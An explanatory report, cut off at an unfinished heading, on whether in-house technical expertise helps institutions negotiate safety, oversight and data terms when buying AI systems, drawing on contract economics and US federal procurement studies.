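# Does in-house technical expertise let client institutions shape the AI systems they buy?

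## What can an institution negotiate when it buys an AI system?

In AI procurement, an organisation obtains an AI system from an outside supplier instead of building one. The buyer, or client institution, may be a government agency, a hospital, a university or a company. The supplier, or vendor, may not have built the underlying model. For example, a firm that sells a city a chatbot often rents the language model from a larger company.

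Most public bodies buy their AI systems. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, and five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves.

In-house technical expertise means having staff who can specify, test and monitor an AI system. Their effect on negotiations is hard to show, even though it seems obvious that they should help, because the institutions that employ them are often also large, well funded and able to turn down a deal. Expertise can also matter only where terms are open to negotiation, and that varies a great deal between purchases.

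### One purchase, from need to renewal

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions. While it is still defining what it needs, almost everything is undecided. The city can describe the problem in its own terms, decide that it does not need AI, or choose between an off-the-shelf product, a customised one and a system built to order. The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that advises governments on purchasing, tells buyers in its *Planning and procurement strategy tips* to make that last choice early and to justify it.

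Next comes the solicitation. A public buyer typically publishes a request for proposals, a document that sets out its needs and invites vendors to respond. The buyer picks the questions and the scoring. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to choose three for a live demonstration. Some cities have added questions about AI, such as what data the vendor trained the system on and under what conditions it tested the system. A question that the buyer forgets at this point is hard to bring back. US federal rules, as described by Kelman, in *Remaking Federal Procurement*, have long told officials to judge proposals strictly on criteria announced in advance. (Steven Kelman headed the Office of Federal Procurement Policy from 1993 to 1997.)

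The contract then fixes the price, the duration and each side's duties. Vendors and cities both arrive with their own lawyers' templates, so much of the bargaining is over whose template to use. Small clauses can cause problems later. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. Cities also had to sign before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees told Johnson and colleagues that they regretted how they had negotiated a contract, having seen the harms only after deployment. The usual solution is a pilot, and the Open Contracting Partnership's *Hacks for better AI procurement* suggests buying only that, or only research and development, before committing to a full product.

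At deployment the buyer can test the system on its own data or population, which is known as local evaluation, and can decide who uses it and for what. The contract determines whether the vendor has to fix a disappointing result. It also determines whether the buyer has a right to logs or audits for monitoring or has to rely on the vendor's willingness to provide them. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends guarantee periods and pre-agreed options, which let the buyer request changes without reopening the contract.

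When a contract comes up for renewal, the buyer regains some of the freedom it had at the start and can renegotiate, run a new competition or leave. Long contracts delay renewal, and cities hesitate to break them, a problem known as vendor lock-in. Shorter contracts help, provided the buyer can take its data when it leaves.

### Safety, oversight and data terms

The most important clauses for AI fall into three classes. Safety terms cover testing, performance thresholds, incident reporting, permitted uses and changes to the model. Oversight terms let the buyer inspect, log, audit, monitor or switch off the system. Data terms set out who owns, keeps and sees the buyer's data and the system's outputs, and who may train models on them.

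The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) has examples of all three. It is a free template for public bodies, aligned with the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring. The Commission calls it a working document and not its official position. Put in plain words, some of its clauses look like this:

| Class | Sample clauses |
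|---|---|
| Safety | Before delivery, the vendor tests the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. If the system stops meeting the contract, the vendor corrects it immediately and informs the buyer. |
| Oversight | The system records events automatically, and the vendor hands over the logs when the contract ends. Staff can halt the system with a stop button. The buyer may audit the vendor once a year, and again after any substantial modification. |
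| Data | The vendor uses the buyer's data only to perform the contract, unless an annex says otherwise. It destroys the data on request and, if asked, proves it. It returns the data in a common file format. |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining audit rights with an explicit "no-train" clause, which bars the vendor from training its models on customer data. Without audit rights, a customer has little way of finding out whether the vendor complied. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists model updates and material changes among its priority provisions. A buyer might, for instance, ask for 90 days' notice before the vendor replaces the model.

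Under the Commission's clauses, the buyer pays the auditor, and also pays the vendor a reasonable fee for its trouble, unless the audit uncovers a breach. Buyers and vendors also negotiate liability. The National Law Review, a legal trade publication, describes "supercaps", which raise the vendor's maximum liability by some multiple for particular harms such as data breaches. A contract can divide tasks and costs, but it cannot change the legal role that the AI Act assigns to each party.

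The template requires the vendor to deliver an "appropriate" level of accuracy but leaves the buyer to specify that level in an annex, which contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." The buyer must also complete the annexes on human oversight and cybersecurity. Any competent lawyer can add the clauses to a contract, but someone still has to decide whether a fraud detector that misses one case in ten is good enough, and on whose cases to measure it.

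### Four routes to the same system

How many of these terms a buyer can get depends heavily on how it buys.

An institution can negotiate the most when it commissions a custom system. Because it writes the specification, it can settle the design, the tests and the ownership of data before the system exists. The Commission's template has an optional clause that lets the buyer, or another firm, use the vendor's datasets to develop the system further.

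With a negotiated licence, the product already exists and the parties bargain over the conditions of use. In interviews for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a study of AI firms and the US Department of Defense, several people described commercial AI sales as two negotiations, one for the product and one for the licence, each with its own price. The vast majority of interviewees disliked giving a customer broad rights over their intellectual property, but they generally accepted that some requirements could change their firm's mind, in exchange for fair compensation and protection against release to third parties. A buyer therefore has room to negotiate broader rights if it pays for them.

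A piggyback purchase means buying under a contract that another public body has already negotiated. It is quick, and the pooled demand can give the original negotiator more leverage. Buyers who join later mostly accept the existing terms. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often did not renegotiate to add their own. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, reports that more than four in five state AI contracts in one dataset came through a single cooperative programme, NASPO ValuePoint, which makes the first contract's wording unusually important.

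The Federation also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida, and found that 77% were boilerplate. Transparency provisions, such as audit rights and reporting duties, were the most common substantive kind. They made up 5.3% of all provisions, or slightly less than one per contract on average. The count doesn't measure how strong these provisions are, but it suggests that little of a typical contract is about AI oversight.

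Accepting standard terms leaves the least room to negotiate, because the vendor offers every customer the same contract. Cities often accept these terms without anyone deciding to. Many let staff use a government payment card to buy tools that fall below the cost threshold for a formal process, and free tools are always below it. The city then accepts the vendor's terms of service as they are.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, read the public terms and documentation of six AI providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable or that the provider would announce changes, and all of them reserved the provider's right to change or discontinue the service. Several providers state notice periods, but in documentation that they can edit at any time. Anthropic, for example, states that it gives 60 days' notice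 before it retires a model, but not in its commercial terms. Providers also did not always keep to their stated periods. Mistral states six months but gave three for one model, and OpenAI did the same. Facchini coded the documents alone, with help from a language model, and notes that enterprise contracts may differ, so these findings may not apply to negotiated licences. Together AI, a hosting platform, gives no guarantee of stability without an order form, which implies that a customer who signs one might get better terms.

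A single purchase can also combine these routes. A city may commission a custom chatbot from a small firm that rents its language model on standard terms. The firm can promise the city a lot about the interface and the data, but it cannot safely promise that the model will stay the same, because nobody has promised that to the firm. Facchini points out that an organisation avoids this problem if it runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own servers, because it then decides when the model changes.

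### Changing the contract, changing the product, walking away

A buyer can shape an AI system through contract terms. It can also change the product by configuring it, having it retrained on local data or getting the vendor to add a feature, and it can refuse or cancel the purchase.

Buyers lose influence over these three at different rates as they move from custom development to standard terms. A buyer who accepts a standard subscription has no influence over the contract and very little over the vendor's model, but can still do a good deal around the model. The Open Contracting Partnership suggests building custom prompts or applications on top of an enterprise licence. Facchini advises organisations to choose a fixed model version where the provider offers one, record which model answered each request, and repeat their tests whenever the provider announces a replacement. Buyers can do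 all of this without the vendor's agreement, but they need someone with the technical skills.

Changes to the vendor's own product are harder to get. Some cities assessed a system's risks before buying it and used the assessment to ask for specific safeguards in its design. Employees also told Johnson and colleagues of cases where they negotiated mitigations or decided against a purchase because of warning signs.

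A buyer can refuse an AI system however it is buying it, though refusing is probably easiest with a monthly subscription and hardest halfway through a custom project. Refusal protects the buyer's own users in any case, but it changes the system only if the vendor minds losing the sale. The vendor's concern about losing the sale gives the buyer leverage, which is the power to make a vendor accept a term because the buyer can credibly go elsewhere or do without. A buyer can have a great deal of leverage without any engineers, or many engineers and little leverage.

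### Knowing, drafting and deciding

An institution's technical expertise is easy to confuse with its contracting capacity, which is its ability to write, negotiate and enforce contracts. It is also easy to confuse with authority, which is the power of the people who spot a problem to stop the purchase or insist on a change.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer* gives a fair picture of how institutions usually divide decisions about buying AI. Procurement staff largely decide the purchasing method, the timetable, the evaluation model and the contract terms. They can only influence the use case, the technical requirements and the rules for AI governance, which belong to other teams, so no single team necessarily controls every decision.

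Institutions with similar technical staff can give them different authority over purchases, so a survey that only counted staff would miss the difference. All seven cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues had IT specialists who supported technology purchases. In one, every employee had to open an IT review before buying new software. In another, departments such as the police and public schools did not have to consult IT, and IT staff sometimes learned of a tool only after a department had bought it.

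### The "smart buyer"

Concern about buyers who cannot judge what they buy long predates AI. In April 1962 David Bell, the US budget director, reported on the government's reliance on research contractors. Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021) recounts that Bell recommended continuing this reliance, but wanted enough competence inside government that contractors' advice would not become the decision. He also saw that competence eroding, partly because contractors were hiring the same scarce people.

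The phrase "smart buyer" took hold in the 1990s. In 1991, the first finding of a federal advisory commission on defence laboratories was that the laboratories exist to supply the expertise that makes the armed services smart buyers. The political scientist Donald Kettl (1994) then applied the idea to government as a whole in *Sharing Power*. He examined cases including telecommunications, toxic waste clean-up and nuclear weapons production, and concluded that government had often been a poor judge of what it bought. Vann (2011), in *Institutional Dimensions of the Government's 'Smart Buyer' Problem*, reduces Kettl's argument to three questions that agencies struggled to answer: what to buy, who to buy it from, and what they had bought.

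People mean different skills by "smart buyer". Kelman holds that an agency can buy a product well without knowing how to make it. It needs to specify requirements, select suppliers and administer the contract, which he regards as different skills from making the product. Wong, Horn and colleagues (2000), in *Maintaining the Government's Ability to Buy Smart*, use the term for scientists and engineers who can match industry's. They surveyed 55 Army staff about what makes a good one. General engineering experience came highest and industrial experience lowest, with recent hands-on research and education in between, though no factor clearly dominated. They also warned that engineers who only monitor contractors gradually lose the ability to do the work. If they are right, a hospital may need staff who have built AI systems in order to buy them well.

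The construction industry's version, the "smart owner", adds authority to expertise. The National Research Council's *Outsourcing Management Functions for the Acquisition of Federal Facilities* (2000) describes an organisation whose staff have the qualifications and authority to plan, guide and evaluate a project. The Council accepted that outsiders could collect data and measure progress, but it wanted the owner to develop the yardsticks and make the overall assessment. For an AI purchase, that would mean a consultant could run the accuracy tests while the buyer decided what score to require, a figure the European template leaves blank.

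British nuclear inspectors check for a similar capability, known as being an "intelligent customer". *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, defines it as the ability to understand when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise it, and evaluate and accept the result. The regulator lists decisions about contractors as a direct contributor to accidents such as the Buncefield oil depot explosion in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010.

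It prefers that these people be direct employees where possible, but an "embedded contractor", who trains and works under the licensee's own arrangements, can also act as the intelligent customer.

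## Why might in-house experts change the terms?

According to *The Effect of Bargaining Power on Contract Design*, a common view in law and economics for about 40 years has been that bargaining power should affect only a contract's price, not its other terms. The reasoning is that if a clause is worth more to the buyer than it costs the vendor, both sides gain by including it, whoever is stronger, and they can then negotiate the price. Practitioners, however, regularly credit bargaining power for the terms they get.

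The argument works only if the buyer knows the clause is possible, knows what it is worth and can tell whether the vendor keeps to it. In-house experts could supply that knowledge.

### Knowing what to ask for

An incomplete contract does not cover every situation that may arise. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) presents a model, based on private construction, in which the buyer decides how incomplete to leave the contract. Filling a gap in advance costs money, but leaving it open risks an expensive renegotiation later.

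Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, give a simplified version. Let τ be the probability that the contract covers whatever happens, T the complexity of the project, and d(τ, T) the cost of writing the specification. The project is worth v to the buyer if the contract covers events, and a smaller amount, v₀, if it doesn't. With a fixed-price contract that costs the buyer c, the buyer can expect to gain

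τv + (1 − τ)v₀ − c − d(τ, T).

The buyer should keep adding detail until the next bit costs as much as it saves. If v is 100 and v₀ is 60, raising τ from 0.7 to 0.8 is worth 4. A purchasing office that would have to spend 6 on the extra detail should leave it out, while an office with an engineer who can do it for 2 should add it. In the model, extra coverage costs more when the project is complex, so experts who lower that cost probably matter most for complicated systems.

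Evidence from building contracts is consistent with this. Building industry sources told Bajari and colleagues that standard contract forms are more common among less experienced buyers, and that very large and experienced buyers may design their own. But because those buyers are large as well as experienced, the comparison can't separate the effect of experience from that of size.

The vendor may see the gap and keep quiet. Herweg and Schmidt (2018), in *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, study buyers who choose a contractor on price alone. A bidder who spots a flaw in the buyer's design does best to hide it, bid low, win, and then charge for the repair when the buyer can no longer switch contractors. The bidder can't easily sell the information beforehand, because proving that the flaw exists gives the information away. The plans for the new Berlin airport made several escalators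 two feet too short. The construction company pointed this out after it had won the contract and asked for a steep price increase. The airport refused to pay, and the builders added a three-step staircase to make up the difference. Herweg and Schmidt acknowledge that the evidence is mostly anecdotal, since no contractor will admit to having known about a flaw before bidding.

A city that asks for an "accurate" chatbot without saying in which languages makes a similar mistake, and a vendor has little reason to correct it before signing. Even a buyer with good lawyers could miss it. *Fix the Price or Price the Fix* treats the available terms as something the parties must put effort into discovering. An engineer might think of a clause that no template contains, such as a right to rerun the city's own test questions after every model update.

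### Judging the vendor's answers

Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that its system detects an infection with 95% accuracy. If one patient in twenty has the infection, a program that always answers "no" is also 95% accurate. Someone who knows this will ask how many infected patients the system misses.

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, give the standard account of why outside information is hard to use without knowledge of one's own. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it, and argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Part of their evidence comes from the psychology of learning. For example, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they understood programming concepts.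 Cohen and Levinthal also cite research showing that companies that do their own research and development make better use of other people's.

Cohen and Levinthal write about innovation, but their idea extends naturally to purchasing. A hospital that has trained a model itself knows where such models tend to fail, even if it never uses the one it trained. They also argue that much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the organisation and takes experience to acquire. An engineer who has just joined a hospital may know machine learning well and still not know that two of its clinics record the same diagnosis differently. If so, hiring experts should improve purchases only after a delay.

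A more awkward implication is "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may not recognise the signs that it should start again. Because a firm needs some expertise to see why expertise is valuable, institutions that hire AI staff may already differ from those that don't, for instance by taking the technology more seriously. A comparison of the two groups would then attribute to the staff advantages that existed before they were hired.

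### Being able to build instead

Experts might also give the buyer alternatives to the vendor's deal. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, distinguishes a bargainer's outside option, which it can take only by ending the talks for good, from its inside option, which it has while they continue. For a house seller, another buyer's firm offer is an outside option, and living in the house until the sale is an inside option. A hospital that could build its own triage tool has an outside option, and one that already runs such a tool also has an inside option.

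A buyer's threat to do the work in-house has to be credible. Few buyers could train a large language model, but a university with a handful of engineers might plausibly run an open-weight one on its own servers. The vendor can often judge how credible the threat is from the buyer's staff, data and deadline. A buyer that has built something similar also has a rough idea of the vendor's costs, which helps it negotiate the price even if it never makes the threat.

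### Checking the work after signature

A contractual right has little value if nobody exercises it. Suppose a vendor saves 10 by skipping the monthly tests a contract requires, and would owe 40 if the buyer found out. On average, the vendor gains by skipping them whenever the chance of discovery is below one in four. If the buyer has nobody to read the test results, that chance may be close to zero.

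A contractor can cause harm without breaching its contract. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a contractor. In their model, the contractor can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cost-cutting saves the contractor c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and the contract is too vague for either kind of change to breach it. The contractor also holds the residual control rights, meaning that it decides whatever the contract leaves open.

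For both sides together, cost-cutting should stop where the extra saving minus the extra harm equals the extra effort, or c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. The contractor ignores the harm and continues until c′(e) = 1. If one more unit of effort saves the contractor 1.2 and reduces quality for the government by 0.9, the contractor goes ahead, although the net benefit of 0.3 is less than the unit of effort. An AI vendor is in a similar position when it moves a customer to a smaller, cheaper model under a contract that lets it change the service.

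Both sides in this model can see quality, but neither can prove it to an outsider, such as a court, so they cannot write it into an enforceable contract. In-house experts could help by turning a complaint such as "the answers have got worse" into a test with a pass mark. Many AI buyers are worse off than the government in the model because they can't see when quality declines.

Competition among vendors could have some of the same effects as in-house expertise. Hart and colleagues point out that if consumers can judge quality and choose among competing suppliers, a supplier that lowers quality to cut costs has to lower its prices too. They thought this plausible for schools but probably wrong for health care. For AI, this suggests that in-house experts and competing vendors may each be more valuable when the buyer has both.

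### Renegotiating as the system changes

Building contracts provide for changes through the "change order", a written amendment that sets out the extra work and the extra pay. Herweg and Schmidt cite an estimate that bargaining over changes to California highway contracts cost between 55 cents and about two dollars for every dollar of change. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimate that adapting highway paving contracts costs about ten percent of the winning bid on average.

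An AI system can change much more often than a road because the vendor updates it. A buyer that kept its original tests can rerun them after an update, show what got worse, and ask for the old version back or a lower price. Without those tests, the buyer has only complaints from users, which the vendor can blame on bad luck or bad prompts.

Experts could also help the buyer get improvements. In the model by Hart and colleagues, the contractor is paid for an improvement outside the original contract only if the government agrees, and the two then split the benefit equally. If an improvement costs the contractor 1 and brings a benefit of 1.6, the contractor receives only 0.8, so it doesn't make the improvement. This problem remains even when the government is fully informed, but it is worse when the buyer can't recognise an improvement, since it will then offer even less.

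### A worked example

Suppose an AI system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs the vendor 40 to supply, so the deal creates a gain of 60. If the two sides split that gain equally, the price is 70 and each gains 30. The equal split is a simplification that holds when both sides are equally patient and neither has an alternative to the deal.

Adding an audit clause that is worth 20 to the buyer and costs the vendor 5 raises the total gain to 75. The price rises to 82.5, and each side gains 37.5, so the vendor has no reason to refuse. A buyer that doesn't know to ask for the clause, or couldn't carry out an audit, ends up without it.

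Now suppose the buyer has an in-house alternative worth 25. If that counts as what the buyer has without a deal, only 50 of the 75 remains to be split. The buyer gets its 25 plus half of the 50, and the price falls to 70. The audit clause stays in because dropping it would still reduce the total.

Finally, if the buyer again has no in-house alternative but the clause costs the vendor 30, the total gain is 50 with the clause and 60 without it. The clause might cost the vendor this much because audits could expose trade secrets, create legal risk, or lead other customers to demand the same right. The parties then leave the clause out, however well informed the buyer is.

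| Situation | Audit clause? | Price | Buyer's gain | Vendor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer does not ask for the clause | No | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Informed buyer, clause costs the vendor 5 | Yes | 82.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| The same, with an in-house alternative worth 25 | Yes | 70 | 50 | 25 |
| Informed buyer, clause costs the vendor 30 | No | 70 | 30 | 30 |

The fall in price from 82.5 to 70 is the least certain result here, though the contract includes the audit clause whether or not the price falls. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found support for the idea that an outside option changes the deal only if the bargainer would really take it. The buyer already gains 37.5 from the deal, so it would not walk away for an alternative worth 25, and the price should stay at 82.5. If the alternative were worth 45, the vendor would have to cut the price to 75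 to keep the customer. The calculation that gives 70 suits a buyer that already has its own system running and can use it throughout the talks.

If a clause costs the vendor 30, experts could still make it worth more than 30 to the buyer by putting the audits to good use, or find a cheaper version, such as testing the system's outputs without looking inside it. The buyer can also pay for the clause only if the price can change. If the vendor sells at a fixed list price of 70 and the clause costs it only 5, agreeing would cut its gain from 30 to 25, so it refuses, even though both sides could have profited at a higher price.

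The example also leaves out the experts' salaries. The audit clause improves the buyer's position by 7.5, which would not pay for an engineer hired for a single purchase. An institution that buys twenty systems can spread the cost across them, so we would expect large buyers to have experts more often even if size gave them no other advantage.

### Size, money and other explanations

Choi and Triantis (2024), in *How Bargaining Power Affects Non-Price Terms in Contracts*, divide bargaining power into lack of competition, the power to dictate terms and the power to commit not to renegotiate. Hiring engineers does not directly give a buyer any of these. Expertise therefore has at least five rivals as an explanation for good terms:

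| Explanation | How it would work | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A vendor minds losing a large customer more, and a large contract justifies the cost of negotiating. | Large buyers get good terms with or without engineers. Small expert buyers get standard ones. |
| Money | A rich buyer can pay for clauses and can afford to wait. | Better terms come with higher prices, and they follow budgets. |
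| Market concentration | With few vendors, the buyer has nowhere else to go. | The same buyer gets better terms where many vendors compete. |
| Internal authority | The people who see the problem can stop the purchase. | Terms improve when existing staff gain a veto, without new hires. |
| Regulation | The law requires a clause, so the buyer can't give it up. | Terms improve for all the buyers that the law covers, at about the same time. |

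Muthoo explains why being able to wait helps a bargainer. In his example, Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally impatient, they probably settle on £60,000, but if Mohan urgently needs a house and Aruna is in no hurry, she gets close to £70,000. A poor buyer is typically more impatient than the seller. A school district whose software contract expires in August may accept terms it would have refused in March.

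He also shows that having fewer options can help a negotiator. A government that has publicly promised not to make a concession bargains better because breaking the promise would harm it so much. A law that forbids a hospital to buy a system without an audit clause would work in a similar way, provided the vendor wants the sale. Such a law could also secure clauses that the buyer would not pay for. If an audit clause is worth 20 to a city and another 15 to affected residents, and costs the vendor 30, it is worth having overall, but a city that counts only its own benefit won't insist on it.

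Size and money are harder to connect to particular clauses. *An Integrated Power and Efficiency Model of Contractual Channel Governance* (2020) contrasts theories in which contracts follow the stronger party's preferences with theories in which they maximise the two parties' joint value. A powerful firm may even prefer a detailed contract with strong safeguards for the weaker side, and profit through the price instead. So a small buyer may have good terms because the vendor charges for them, not because the buyer has leverage.

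More competition isn't always better for the buyer either. In US defence procurement, having more bidders lowered prices but worsened cost overruns and delays, according to *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*.

### How expertise could fail or backfire

An institution may have too few experts to matter. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", people who follow outside developments and translate them for their colleagues. One or two gatekeepers are not enough if their colleagues can't understand the translation, and gatekeeping works poorly when technology changes fast and nobody knows which part of the organisation will need the information. A city's only data scientist might write an excellent specification for one chatbot while the police, the schools and the water department buy theirs without her.

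Experts may also be too close to vendors. The people who understand a product best have often worked for the company that makes it or hope to. Cohen and Levinthal count close relationships with suppliers as a source of useful knowledge, but those relationships can also make a buyer slow to complain. Hart and colleagues say that a politician who is merely lazy or unmotivated may write bad contracts and fail to enforce good ones, and an expert official can be unmotivated too.

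Overconfidence is harder to detect, because it looks like competence. An engineer who trusts her own quick test may waive the vendor's duty to run a proper one, or accept weak terms because she expects to fix any problem herself. Cohen and Levinthal mention the "competency trap", in which decent results from an inferior method keep an organisation from learning a better one. They also cite a finding by Katz and Allen that project groups communicate less with outsiders the longer their members have worked together. At the extreme, specialists who share the same background stop taking in outside ideas, known as "not-invented-here" syndrome.

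That syndrome can tip a buyer towards building when it should buy. In the worked example, suppose the staff believe their in-house alternative is worth 80 when it is really worth 25. The deal creates only 75 in total, so no price satisfies them. They build, and the buyer ends up with 25 instead of the 37.5 or 50 it could have had. Patronage can push the same way. Hart and colleagues show that it leads to too much in-house work, because public jobs win votes, whereas corruption leads to too much contracting out, because firms will pay bribes for the right to run a private facility.

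Experts also serve whatever aims their employer has. A buyer that wants fewer restrictions on a system can have its engineers argue for that.

### Telling expertise from its rivals

Simply finding that institutions with experts have better contracts would not settle much, since every explanation in the table could produce the same pattern. These tests would tell more:

- Compare buyers of similar size and budget that bought the same kind of system from the same vendor under the same law, where only some had experts.
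- Follow one institution as experts arrive or leave, allow time for newcomers to learn the organisation, and check whether their power to block a purchase changed too.
- Find out what the buyer asked for as well as what it got. If it never asked for an audit right, it may have lacked knowledge. If it asked and the vendor refused, it probably lacked leverage, or the clause cost the vendor too much.
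- Look at which clauses differ. Expertise should matter most for those that are easy to overlook and cheap for the vendor, such as the choice of test data, and least for those that expose trade secrets.
- Check whether the buyer used its rights, for example by running the tests, reading the logs or holding the audit.
- Check whether the system itself changed, and whether the vendor made the change because of this buyer or was already making it for everyone.

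## Do more expert agencies get better contracts in general?

Economists have combined detailed government purchasing records with published, anonymous data on US federal staff to find out whether better-staffed offices get more out of their contractors. None of this research is about AI, and most of it covers US federal agencies, which are larger than a typical hospital or city. It is still the best evidence on cause and effect, because the economists tried to separate the effect of the buyer's staff from that of everything else about the buyer.

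It is hard to tell whether expertise gets agencies better contracts, because agencies with hard problems tend to hire good people. An agency that buys spacecraft needs better engineers than one that buys office chairs, but its contracts will probably still run late more often, so a simple comparison can make expertise look harmful. Economists therefore look for staff changes unrelated to an office's contracts, such as a death or a retirement, and track how the contracts perform afterward.

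### Experts nearby and the right to intervene

The closest parallel to buying AI systems is the research that US agencies pay private firms to do. Agencies mostly choose between grants and cooperative agreements. Under a grant, the firm's lead scientist makes nearly all the decisions and reports to the agency periodically, often once a year. Under a cooperative agreement, government scientists share in the decisions, see results much sooner and can often stop the project early. These powers correspond to oversight terms in an AI contract. One agreement between the Department of Energy and Mascoma, a biorefining company, required department staff to attend the company's meetings, reviews and tests.

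*Public Contracting for Private Innovation* (Bruce, de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2018) examines whether agencies choose cooperative agreements rather than grants more often when they have staff who understand the work. The working paper, which the *Strategic Management Journal* published in 2019, covers 4,074 awards to firms between 2000 and 2011, of which 916 were cooperative agreements and 3,158 were grants.

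To measure expertise, they used federal personnel records, which sort jobs into 59 occupational groups. To see which groups' skills a project needed, they searched its description for words from each group's job titles. They checked which of those groups had at least one member working for the sponsoring bureau within 100 miles of the research site, which is about as far as someone can drive for a half-day meeting and get home in one working day. If a project needed three groups and the bureau had two of them nearby, the project scored 0.67.

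A bureau with every relevant group nearby was about 11 percentage points more likely to choose a cooperative agreement than a bureau with none. But few bureaus came close to full coverage. The average coverage score was 0.06, and a difference of one standard deviation (0.16) would change the likelihood by roughly two points. Agencies also preferred cooperative agreements for early-stage research, where it is hardest to tell a firm's bad luck from its lack of effort.

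About 33% of the cooperative agreements led to a patent, compared with 7% of the grants. Much of this gap could come from differences in who received each type of award. Large firms held three-quarters of the cooperative agreements but only 13% of the grants, and they may patent more under any contract.

Bruce and colleagues dealt with this by first estimating how likely each award was to be a cooperative agreement, given its expertise score, the firm's size and earlier patents, the funding and several other features. They then gave more weight to awards whose form was unlikely, such as grants that resembled cooperative agreements, because these best show how similar projects do under the other form. They estimated that the average cooperative agreement was 28 percentage points more likely to produce a patent than it would have been as a grant. Making the average grant a cooperative agreement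 would have raised its chance of producing a patent by only 8 points.

Agencies had a reason not to convert every grant into a cooperative agreement. Cooperative agreements produced fewer patents where nearby government scientists had many agreements to oversee, so adding one could reduce the number of patents from the others.

The weighting can balance only what was recorded, and nobody recorded how promising a project looked to the officials who chose its form. The expertise score also has gaps, because 31% of the awards had no description or one that matched none of the 59 groups. If experts lead to cooperative agreements and these lead to patents, then projects near experts should produce more patents. The paper's appendix tests this chain with a standard method called two-stage least squares. The result is the most troubling in the paper, because the estimated effect of cooperative agreements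 on patents was indistinguishable from zero. Bruce and colleagues regard the method as unsuitable for an outcome as rare as a patent, and three other two-stage methods gave results consistent with their main one. The test may also be too weak to detect a real effect. If experts raise the share of cooperative agreements by 11 points, and each agreement raises the chance of a patent by 28 points, the share of projects with a patent would rise by only about 3 points.

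The evidence linking experts to oversight rights is therefore stronger than the evidence linking oversight rights to patents. But we can infer little about bargaining even from the first link, because the agency's call for proposals may fix the form of the agreement in advance, and firms normally have little room to negotiate afterwards. Bruce and colleagues expect that most firms would prefer a grant, which gives them more freedom. So the result suggests that experts make an agency want oversight rights, or feel able to use them, but it doesn't show that experts help an agency win those rights from a vendor that can refuse.

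The sample also leaves out the Department of Defense and all ordinary procurement contracts, in which the government pays for the work and owns the resulting patents. A city that buys a chatbot is probably more like an ordinary procurement customer than a research funder.

### Offices that grade their own work

Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, studied ordinary contracts for services and public works. They measured competence with a government survey that asks federal employees to rate the overall quality of their work unit's output. They matched the answers for 96 bureaus between 2010 and 2015 to records of delays, cost overruns and renegotiations.

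A simple comparison of agencies would mislead. In a 2019 version of their paper, Decarolis and colleagues reported that the two agencies rated lowest for competence, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Justice, had fewer delays and smaller overruns than the two rated highest, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They attributed this to the complexity of what the top agencies buy.

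To get round the problem, they used deaths among employees, particularly relatively young and well-paid white-collar staff. They reasoned that such a death disrupts an office, especially a badly run one, but is unrelated to how difficult the office's contracts are. The method divides the effect of deaths on delays by their effect on competence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deaths lower an office's competence score by a tenth of a standard deviation and lengthen its delays by 2.3%. The estimate would then be that a drop of a full standard deviation in competence lengthens delays by 23%.

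That is the size of the effect they found for delays. A rise of one standard deviation in competence also cut cost overruns by 29% and roughly halved the number of renegotiations. These estimates were about ten times larger than those from an ordinary regression.

The division works only if deaths affect contracts through competence alone. Colleagues may also grieve or have to take over the dead person's files, and either could delay a contract. In the invented example, if grief caused half of the 2.3%, the true effect of competence would be half as large as the estimate. The survey question is also general, so a good score might reflect skilled engineers, a good manager or a cheerful office.

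#### What happened to the NASA comparison

The study became known partly for estimating what would happen if every bureau became as competent as NASA. The abstract of the first version, as quoted by the John Locke Foundation, a US think tank, estimated 7.2 million fewer days of delay and a $13.5 billion drop in price renegotiations between 2010 and 2015. The March 2019 version gave 4.8 million days and $6.7 billion of cost overruns. The December 2019 version kept the same number of days but raised the dollar figure to $14.7 billion, and it used a single NASA bureau, the John Glenn Research Center, as the benchmark.

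The abstract of the published article has no NASA comparison, but it keeps the finding that competence reduces delays, overruns and renegotiations. The percentage effects on delays and overruns were the same in both 2019 versions, so they look more dependable than any total in days or dollars.

#### Skills or cooperation

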